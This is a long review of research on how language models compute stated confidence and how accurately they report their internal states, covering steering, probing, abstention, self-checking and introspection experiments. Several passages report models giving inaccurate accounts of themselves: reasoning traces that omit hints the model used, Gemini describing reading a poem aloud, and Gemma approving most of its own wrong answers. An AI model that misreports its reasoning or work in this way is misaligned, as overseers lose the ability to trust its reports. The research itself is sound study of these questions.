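*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model works out its confidence when asked for it or earlier. The paper mainly studies Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Gemma answered trivia questions, then received each question and its answer in a new prompt and, without any reasoning, chose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It got 77.4% of the questions right, and its confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71.

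These models process text from left to right, so the activations at one token can't depend on later tokens. In the experiment's prompt, a line break came between the answer and the request for a rating. Any confidence signal at the line break must therefore have formed before the request.

Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62 successive processing layers. Steering at the colon just before Gemma's rating worked best at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect, even though a probe could detect confidence there too, so a successful probe isn't enough to show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

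To test whether the line break only holds a summary of the answer, the researchers swapped its activations between questions. When they replaced the activations from a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Activations from another high-confidence question had less effect. In the patching test, scrambling the answer lowered confidence to the lowest class, and restoring only the line break's activations partly reversed the drop.

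Attention blocking suggests that the confidence signal passes from the answer to the line break and then to the rating. The test used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking it from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came from earlier layers. Each block covered only 12 layers at a time and left most ratings unchanged. The researchers consider the path through the line break the main route, but not the only one.

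They conclude that confidence forms automatically as the model produces its answer. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the signal exists before Gemma is asked for a rating than that it existed when Gemma first answered, because the prompt opened by telling Gemma that it would see an answer it had given before. That sentence doesn't mention a rating, but it could encourage the model to assess the answer as it reads.

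The signal also contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, the average token probability predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Some of the extra 38% could come from misleading cues, such as the fame of the question's subject.

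These results are hard to reconcile with Podolak and Verma's view that a model has no confidence to report until it has written out alternatives. Gemma wrote only a short answer, yet its confidence predicted correctness moderately well. Reasoning can still add to what the model has stored. The researchers repeated several tests on Magistral Small, a reasoning model, and again found a confidence signal at the line break after the answer. But ablating that position had little effect, because tokens throughout the reasoning trace also carried the signal.

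### Separate directions for confidence and correctness

Even if a model's activations contain information about correctness, its stated confidence could be inaccurate because it may draw on something else. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that this happens. They studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used separate prompts to ask a model to solve a problem and to ask how confident it was that it could. They then trained one probe to predict how often the model succeeded over repeated attempts and another to predict its stated confidence.

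In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in success and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite).

That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The activations also came from different prompts, and two perpendicular probes can still give correlated scores. Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests on matched activations. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted success, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they removed the ten that best predicted confidence, the success probe kept 72% to 96%. The two kinds of information seem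 largely separate, though not entirely, since the strongest correlation between them was 0.40.

Miao and Ungar also compared directions built from differences in average activations. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it asked for both a solution and a confidence, the similarity was as low as −0.63, so the two directions pointed partly opposite ways. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt told the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, and they read the activations before the model had written anything. The reasoning did not yet exist, so it can't have disturbed the confidence, though being asked to solve the problem might have. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that confidence improves when a model reasons before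 stating it.

On mathematics problems, the researchers could steer Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. They then used the success probe to choose a target confidence for each question and steered the model towards it. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to express it in their stated confidence. The steering results don't establish this, because the information about success came from a probe trained on graded answers. Someone with that probe could use its prediction directly and ignore the model's stated confidence. The probe also used activations from before the model attempted the problem, so it may have learned which problems are hard for any model. The study doesn't report AUROC for the steered confidence.

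Other evidence suggests that stated confidence can change for reasons besides the model's uncertainty. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with confidence derived from token probabilities, and reports that the tone of a prompt can raise stated confidence without improving the match between the two. Asking a model to reflect its internal probabilities didn't by itself fix the mismatch.

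### Keeping or withholding an answer

A confidence signal could influence a model's behaviour even if the model never states it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Their experiment had four phases:

| Phase | What the model did | What the researchers tested |
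|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chose an answer, with no option to abstain | Confidence from token probabilities, and stated confidence |
| 2 | Saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain | Whether confidence from phase 1 predicts abstention |
| 3 | Did the same while the researchers steered its activations | Whether changing confidence changes abstention |
| 4 | Followed an instruction to abstain below a given confidence | Whether the model applies a threshold |

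In phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token-probability confidence from phase 1 predicted whether it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%. Abstaining raised its accuracy somewhat, from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it answered.

Phase 3 required access to activations, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Across the most responsive layers, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

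This is clear evidence that the direction controls abstention, but the direction may not represent only confidence. The researchers built it by contrasting questions where one answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where it was only slightly more probable, so it could partly represent a readiness to choose the option to abstain. They also report that shifts in confidence account for 67.1% of steering's effect, but they measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and of abstaining. Because Gemma always chose the most probable option, this gap determined whether it abstained, so it was bound to explain much of the effect.

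Withholding more answers didn't improve accuracy much either. Gemma answered 93% of the questions under the strongest push towards high confidence and got 53.7% of those right. Under the strongest push towards low confidence, it answered only 33.5% and got 59.2% of those right.

In phase 4, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer whenever its confidence exceeded a given threshold. It abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the threshold closely. Their fitted model implies that GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%.

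Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for token probability, which was a better predictor of correctness. But the steering experiment doesn't show that stated confidence affects abstention, because the researchers derived the steering direction from token probabilities.

Kumaran later filled this gap with a direction built from stated confidence. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. They were not told that they would later choose whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Averaged over 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. Token probability predicted both about equally well.

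A gap of this kind can arise even if stated confidence is an honest estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, however many of its confident answers are wrong. But in models without long reasoning, the part of stated confidence that token probability couldn't predict was no guide to correctness and still predicted the later decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64. If token probability captures most of the evidence for an answer, this suggests that stated confidence includes a readiness to stand by the answer that is separate from that evidence.

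Probes on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, gave similar results. Just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it, activations predicted whether Gemma would withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran then took the direction for stated confidence, removed the part it shared with token probability, and steered with the remainder. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma withhold more answers. The models didn't see their earlier ratings when they decided, so the written number can't have caused the decision. The rating and the decision seem to depend on the same internal state.

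### Predicting the model's verdict on its own answer

Confidence can also predict what a model will say when asked to check its work. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. It then saw each answer again, said whether it was correct, and gave a second answer.

The researchers trained predictors of Gemma's yes-or-no verdict. A predictor that used token probability and whether the answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.766, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.865. This shows that Gemma's two self-assessments, its stated confidence and its verdict, agree beyond what token probability and correctness can explain, but not that either is right. As a predictor of correctness, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, slightly below the 0.76 of token probability.

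When asked to check its answers, Gemma missed most of its errors. It approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, which implies an AUROC of about 0.65 for correctness. A "no" was a good reason to doubt an answer, since roughly five out of six rejected answers were wrong, but Gemma approved about nine answers in ten, so a "yes" gave little reassurance. Among wrong answers alone, stated confidence predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.737, meaning Gemma tended to approve the mistakes it had been confident about. Asking it to check was therefore least useful for confident mistakes, where a user most needed help.

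The signal at the line break after the answer seems to affect this verdict too. Scrambling the answer almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and restoring the line break's activations recovered about 74% of that ability. Ablating the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

Gemma's verdict on an answer was closely linked to whether it then changed that answer. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. Only about a third of the changes produced a correct answer, but overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Neither stated confidence nor the strength of the verdict predicted which changes would succeed. A probe at the line break predicted this slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.614, so the activations held a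 little information about success that didn't appear in Gemma's replies.

### Changing the number in the middle of a solution

Some AI agents state a confidence after each step so that another program can decide when to go back. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether this confidence falls when a step goes wrong. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters worked through mathematics problems, and after each step wrote their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solution but couldn't see the confidences, located the first wrong step in each faulty solution. Its judgments agreed with a human check on 28 of 30 solutions.

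At 2,017 first errors, the models' average confidence in the solution so far ranged from 95.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 99.9% for Phi-4. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

Later steps are more likely to come after a mistake, so a step's position alone separated sound steps from those at or after the first error with an AUROC of about 0.7. To remove this effect, Theron compared only steps at the same position. The AUROC of the models' stated confidence was then between 0.500 and 0.561. Theron didn't examine activations, so the models may have had internal signs of the errors that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

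Theron then cut solutions off after the first wrong step, replaced both confidences with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. He did the same after sound steps. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

| Model | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Sound step, 95% | Sound step, 10% | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 36% |
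| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% | 45% |

After a wrong step, the lower number raised final-answer accuracy by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points compared with the 95% condition. Part of this gain may come from the 95% condition discouraging corrections. Compared with the model's own unedited numbers, the gain was 1.8 to 21.5 points. After a sound step, the lower number led models to abandon good work, and accuracy fell by 3.5 to 18.1 points.

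The last column shows when inserting doubt is worthwhile. Suppose a monitor flags steps for a 10% confidence, and a share π of the flagged steps are really wrong. If the lower number adds G points after wrong steps and costs L points after sound ones, the net change is

πG − (1 − π)L

which is positive when π is greater than L / (G + L). For Llama, this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, so more than half of the flags would have to be right. The models' own confidence could hardly supply such flags, since it barely changed when they made a mistake.

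The stated confidence had a larger effect when the prompt also told models to re-examine earlier steps if their confidence in the solution fell below 50%. With a stated confidence of 10%, Llama reached a correct answer after 32.5% of its wrong steps, and Phi-4 after 38.5%. But Llama's accuracy after sound steps fell to 53.4%, 22.8 points lower than with a stated confidence of 95%.

Theron also expressed doubt in words by adding a sentence that began with "Wait" and stated that the step probably contained an error. Without the extra instruction, this helped more than the 10% confidence in every model, and raised Llama's rate of correct answers to 35.2%. The sentence pointed to a particular step, so it carried more information than a low number. Theron also knew where the mistake was when writing it, so the result shows how models respond to accurate written doubts but not whether they can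 produce them.

Of the four models, Phi-4 had the least informative stated confidence but responded most strongly when that confidence was changed. Its AUROC was 0.500 because it almost always wrote 100%, yet replacing 95% with 10% made it about twelve times as likely to recover from an error. The exact size of that effect is uncertain because it comes from only 25 interrupted solutions. Still, stated confidence can change what a model does next without indicating whether its last step was right, so evidence that it affects behavior can't replace checking it against graded answers.

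## How accurate are models' reports about their other internal states?

Most of what models report about their other internal states is unreliable, although after training they can predict simple features of their own output better than another model can. Besides asking models about their confidence, researchers have asked them to predict their own behaviour, explain their decisions, estimate their settings and notice changes to their activations.

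### Does introspection require privileged access?

Introspection ordinarily means learning about one's own mind by looking inward. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a lightweight definition for language models, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

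Comșa and Shanahan discuss two kinds of report by Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no way to do. They conclude that the model was imitating how human writers describe their work, so the report wasn't introspective.

Comșa and Shanahan also considered a model's report of its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. The model isn't told its temperature, but a high one tends to make its text erratic. In one exchange at a low temperature, Gemini correctly estimated from the consistency of its responses that the setting was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the report.

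Anyone else who read the text could have made the same estimate. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but they learned of it from the thermometer, as a doctor would. The paper therefore requires privileged access, meaning that the process behind the report must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a copy of the network and enough computing power could work out almost anything about its internal states.

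One study tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models could report their own sampling temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models also judged the temperature used to generate their own and other models' sentences. They did no better than chance, and they were no more accurate on their own sentences than on other models'.

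Reports this inaccurate also fail the lightweight definition. But temperature is an unfavourable test of privileged access, because the software applies it after the network has scored the possible next tokens. The network receives information about the setting only through the text.

Whether accurate confidence ratings count as introspection also depends on the definition. They could count under the lightweight definition, because Gemma's ratings depend on activations that form before anyone asks for a rating. They mostly wouldn't count under the stricter one, because other models usually predict a model's correctness about as well as the model itself does.

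### Models that predict their own output

The largest self-advantage comes from a task in which a model predicts what it would write. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might be asked what the second character of its reply would be if it were prompted to continue a list of animals. It had to answer without first writing out the reply or any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the actual prompt and checked its prediction against its reply.

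Researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new datasets.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The swap-test formula gives a self-advantage of ½ × (16.7 + 12.8), or about 15 percentage points. More data would probably not have closed this gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Swap tests for correctness found almost no self-advantage on ordinary question sets.

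The difference between the two tasks may explain this. The second character of a reply depends only on the model, which could compute the reply internally and then report that character. Whether the reply is correct also depends on the world, as Binder and colleagues point out. A model that would answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia can correctly predict that the second letter of its reply will be "y", even though the reply is wrong.

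GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour also shifted when that behaviour changed. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 examples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour, which changed how GPT-4o behaved on other prompts too. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, even though the new examples contained no predictions.

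This ability is narrow. Before training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common output. After training, they still failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, perhaps because a whole review is too much to work out internally. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether hints or questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answers (74.5% accuracy for Llama, 76.5% for GPT-4o). The training didn't consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge either.

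### Separating self-knowledge from resemblance

Although both models trained on the same model's behaviour, GPT-4o and Llama are very different, so some of the 15-point advantage could come from each model being more like itself than like the other.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, took resemblance into account. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference directly from its token probabilities:

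direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model questions about the sentences, such as which of the two was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match a nearly identical model's. The 21 models included copies of the same model trained from different random starting points, which are about as similar as two separate models can be.

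In 294 sentence pairs on which the models didn't all agree, the researchers found that a model's answers matched its own direct preferences no better than those of a near-copy. The correlation between answers and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Four further tests, in which models chose the better next word for 1,000 passages each, gave the same result. The models could answer the grammar questions well, so misunderstanding the questions doesn't explain the failure.

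The wording of the questions limits what this result shows. A model asked which sentence is better English can answer from its knowledge of grammar without consulting its own probabilities, just as people accept sentences as grammatical that they would never use. The result is a good reason not to treat such answers as a readout of the model's probabilities. It is weaker evidence about what a model could report if someone asked about those probabilities directly, or trained it to report them as Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own output.

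### Noticing a change in the activations

Researchers can create a known internal state in a model and check the model's reports against it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything. Sometimes the model reported that something was unusual, and occasionally it named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but the paper describes the ability as highly unreliable and reports that models still failed most of the time.

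The model raised no false alarms in 100 control trials where Lindsey had not implanted a concept. The true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 3%, which makes a positive report strong evidence even if the model misses most implanted concepts. A hypothetical model that noticed one concept in five and never raised a false alarm would have an AUROC of only 0.60, yet all its positive reports would be right. Similarly, a hedge in an ordinary answer is more useful than the absence of one, but hedges produce far more false alarms.

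Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, accept Lindsey's result as a demonstration of privileged access, but as their title suggests, the effect seems not to depend on which concept the researcher implants. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reviews other follow-ups and reports that models detect an implant far more reliably than they identify it. The implant can also make a model more likely to answer "yes", whether or not it has detected the implant.

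A model could also name the concept without detecting its own internal state, because activations that represent bread make the word "bread" more likely in almost any sentence, including one about the model's thoughts. Ferrara calls this leakage, and contrasts it with access, in which one part of the network reads the state of another.

Ferrara tested whether eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters could detect changes to their own computation, and found no such ability. Ferrara altered a model's activations, for example by rescaling them or setting them to zero, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. The largest test used 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs from two models. The yes-or-no replies had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Qwen2.5-7B always replied that nothing had changed, and Mistral-7B nearly always reported a change.

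The activations did contain the information, since a probe at the altered layer distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. When Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen to report one such alteration, the copy was right on all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered test runs. A model of this size can therefore learn to report the alteration, but apparently doesn't from ordinary training.

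Qwen's confidence was more informative than its yes-or-no reply. Qwen always replied that nothing had changed, so its reply was correct only in unaltered runs. Its average confidence that nothing had changed was 86% in unaltered runs and 62% in altered ones, and its confidence predicted whether the reply was correct with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.577 to 0.719).

GLM-4-9B was the only other model whose confidence predicted the accuracy of its reports, with an AUROC of 0.587. Ferrara treats that result as suggestive because the two models' AUROCs were the highest of eight and the analysis didn't correct for selecting them.

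Even Qwen's result may not involve any access to the alteration, because disturbing a network could lower its confidence about everything. Asking the model during the same disturbance how sure it is that Paris is in France would help distinguish a general loss of confidence from doubt about this particular report.

### Explanations of a decision

A model's account of why it made a decision is closer to uncertainty reasoning, since both are written in sentences and may mention specific facts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether such accounts help an observer predict what the model will do next. Eighteen models made two-way decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Five models, four of which were also among the eighteen, then predicted each model's decision on a similar case that differed in at most two details. They predicted once with the explanation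 and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, about 35% of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

Some of this gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. When a model's decision stayed the same on the second case, the predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. Almost any sensible explanation might reduce this bias, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision.

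| Explained model's family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations improved prediction accuracy more than outsiders' explanations did, but the outsiders' explanations provided at least 88% of the benefit. The difference was largest for GPT-5, at only about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers see this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But every outside explanation came from another family, so the experiment can't rule out that the advantage came from resemblance between models. A near-copy of GPT-5.2 that had never seen its decision process might have explained its decisions equally well.

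Explanations can also mislead. For the ten models with published figures, all five predictors were wrong in 6% to 15% of cases when they had the explanation, though some would have been wrong without it too. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

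The same models rated their confidence in each decision as high, medium or low:

| Stated confidence | Rise in prediction accuracy from the explanation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.9 points | 57.3% |
| Medium | 10.2 points | 58.1% |
| Low | 4.5 points | 67.8% |

Confidence predicted how useful the explanation was, but not whether the decision was correct. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence is better at predicting whether a model will stand by an answer than whether the answer is right. The models rarely chose "low" confidence, and the pattern was inconsistent among the smaller open models. Some outcomes may also be impossible to predict from a short profile, which would limit how well confidence could predict correctness.

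Other researchers look for influences that a model leaves out of its account. They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to one option, and check whether the model switches to that option. If it does, the hint influenced the answer, and an honest account should mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that reasoning traces often omit hints that the models used. A model reasoning about its uncertainty can therefore list several doubts that sound reasonable but leave out the real weakness in its answer, such as its reliance on an unreliable hint.

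*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that hint tests will become less informative because newer models fall for hints less often. This decline would make the tests harder to run, but it wouldn't show that models had become better at reporting what influences them.

### Learning to choose before learning to report

A model can follow a rule well and still describe it badly. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had preferences, such as how much distance, room size and noise matter in a hotel, but the model saw only the choices. The researchers later asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature, and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its own choices.

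| Training steps | Correlation of choices with the hidden preferences | Correlation of reports with the model's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The reports became accurate long after the choices did, without any training on reports. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not become accurate in the same way.

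The researchers reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded, meaning that the process described in the report also caused it. To look for grounding, they trained small add-ons to the network, each for one new character. They scored how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two sets of scores. The similarity averaged 0.34 for 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 for 32 with inaccurate ones. If the similarities in each group were normally distributed, they would distinguish the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.82.

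That is useful evidence about a group of models, but it isn't enough to establish that one model's report is accurate. Low similarity is weaker evidence of an inaccurate report than high similarity is of an accurate one, because a model could produce a correct description through a process unrelated to its choices.

### Why uncertainty is easier to check

Each of these experiments needed something to compare the report with, and often the researchers had to build it themselves.

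| Subject of the report | What researchers compare it with | Who can check it in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in an answer | The correct answer | Anyone who learns the correct answer |
| Own future output | The actual output | Anyone who can run the model |
| Reasons for a decision | Decisions on similar cases | Anyone who can run the model, but only in part |
| Preference between sentences | Token probabilities | Anyone with access to those probabilities |
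| A change to the activations | A change the researchers made | Nobody, since there is no known change |
| Suffering or unmet desires | No agreed measure | Nobody at present |

Testing a model's stated confidence requires only a set of marked answers. A hospital that uses a model to read charts could compare the model's stated confidence with later diagnoses without knowing anything about how the network works.

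This check, though, tests how well a model predicts whether its answer is correct, not how accurately it describes its internal state. Confidence can be well calibrated even if it comes only from an impression that the question is hard. Written doubts often mix claims about the world with claims about the model. "The date may be 1847 instead of 1874" is about the world, and an encyclopedia can settle it. Looking up the date can't confirm or refute "I have only a vague memory of the date," because a vague memory can be correct.

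Accurate reports of confidence are therefore a poor reason to trust a model's reports about states that nobody can check. Developers can train a model to report its confidence accurately by using answers marked right or wrong, as RLCR does. They have no such answers for a report about suffering, so training can reward only what sounds right to the people or models judging it. Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud shows that a false report can sound natural.

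The shared cues that help a model predict its own correctness, such as the difficulty of the question, also don't help it answer questions about its desires. Even where models have a self-advantage, it can disappear on a similar task, as it did when Llama predicted whether follow-up questions would sway it.

Internal measurements might eventually support some reports that can't be checked from outside, but researchers first have to test the measurements in cases where they know the truth. The similarity measure in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* separates accurate from inaccurate reports about preferences that the researchers invented, such as preferences for choosing hotels. Using it to judge a model's report of suffering would mean assuming that it works for suffering too.

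## How should a test of uncertainty reasoning be set up?

A good test would keep every question and answer fixed and change only the extra text that a correctness classifier reads. Control texts could then show whether better predictions come from the model's reasons for doubt or from something simpler, such as a verdict in words. The protocol below is a new proposal that no published study has run in full. Researchers have so far tried only the steps credited to a named source.

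### Answers first, doubts afterwards

The researcher has one model answer every question, grades the answers, and stores each question with its solution (the reasoning trace and the answer). After that, the same model receives a stored solution and writes its uncertainty reasoning (the "analysis"). Because the solutions are fixed, the test avoids the main flaw of Appendix G, whose two classifiers read solutions from different models. Damani and colleagues already generated several analyses of one fixed answer, so this step needs no new technique.

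Their prompt let the length of the analysis reveal the model's confidence. A stricter prompt would ask for exactly three specific ways the answer could be wrong and tell the model not to say how likely they are. But a model that finds nothing wrong would have to invent something, and fixing the number of doubts removes what may be the most useful information in the text. Running both prompts would show how much information the strict one loses.

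The model should state its confidence in a separate request after writing the analysis. Otherwise it might write the analysis to justify a number it has already given.

### Removing the verdict

The researcher deletes confidence figures and overall verdicts from the model's analysis, so that a classifier has to rely on the reasons. Deleting every number would also damage reasons such as "the date may be 1847 instead of 1874."

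Deleting whole sentences is safer than rewriting them. When Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit reasoning traces, it may have left the correct ones sounding more confident than the incorrect ones. If a model does the deleting, it should see only the analysis, so that it can't judge the answer.

To check the deletions, the researcher trains a simple word-count model to predict the stated confidence from the edited analysis, then tests it on other questions. Some success is acceptable, because the analysis may still contain good reasons for doubt. For example, one that points out that no paragraph gives the actor's nationality ought to predict low confidence. A fairer standard than complete failure is how well the same kind of model predicts confidence from the question and solution alone. If the analysis gives better predictions, the researcher looks at the words with the largest weights.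 Words like "minor" and "solid" suggest that verdicts remain, while "paragraph" and "nationality" probably belong to reasons. The researcher should do this on questions outside the final test, to avoid tuning the deletions to it.

A word counter will miss subtler verdicts, such as a dismissive tone. The researcher can also give the classifier the stated confidence both with and without the analysis. An analysis that only repeats the number in words will then add little. It could still add something if the model states 95% for nearly everything but varies its wording, so the deletions are still needed.

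### The same classifier with different inputs

Every classifier starts from the same base model and trains on the same questions. Only the input differs:

| Input | What it adds to the input above it |
|---|---|
| Question | The topic and apparent difficulty |
| Question and answer | A chance to use knowledge of whether the answer is right |
| Question and full solution | The steps, the wording and any doubts in the trace |
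| Question, solution and analysis | The model's own review of its answer |

The comparison between the last two rows is the central one. The researcher repeats it with the stated confidence added to both.

Xiao and colleagues used versions of the first three inputs and found that accuracy rose at each step. Including the answer raised it by about 4 percentage points for classifiers trained on one model's record and by about 7 for a classifier trained on the records of eight models. They attribute the further gain from including the full response to how the model phrased its answer. That gain probably also reflects the quality of the model's reasoning, because the responses averaged 198 tokens and those to mathematics questions often contained long reasoning.

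Each input needs its own training run, because a classifier trained with analyses would face an unfamiliar format without them, as the RLCR model did. Results also vary by chance between training runs. Xiao and colleagues' two runs of Qwen2.5-7B on the same task differed by 0.011 in AUROC, more than a third of a gain of 0.03. Training each classifier five times and averaging the results would reduce this noise.

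### Control texts

If the analysis improves prediction, the improvement might have nothing to do with the model's doubts. The controls replace the analysis with other texts, and the researcher trains a new classifier on each. For the question about the year 2100, they might look like this:

| Text added to the solution | Example | What the own analysis must beat it to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Own analysis | The rule about dividing by 4 has an exception for some century years, and I did not check whether 2100 is one of them. | |
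| Neutral text | I divided 2100 by 4 and got 525, a whole number, so I treated 2100 as a leap year and gave 366 days. | The gain comes from length or from repeating the solution |
| Analysis of a different question | I relied on memory for the date of the treaty, and a later treaty has a similar name. | The gain comes from the style or tone of an analysis |
| Another model's analysis | 2100 ends in two zeros, so I should have divided by 400 as well as by 4. | Any model that examined the answer could have supplied the information |

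For the neutral text, the same model summarises its solution without judging it. Each summary should be as long as the analysis of the same answer, because the length of an analysis can reveal its verdict. If the lengths match, both classifiers receive that clue, so it can't explain a difference between them. A summary is a stricter control than an unrelated passage because it repeats the solution's main steps, and repeating them might help a small classifier.

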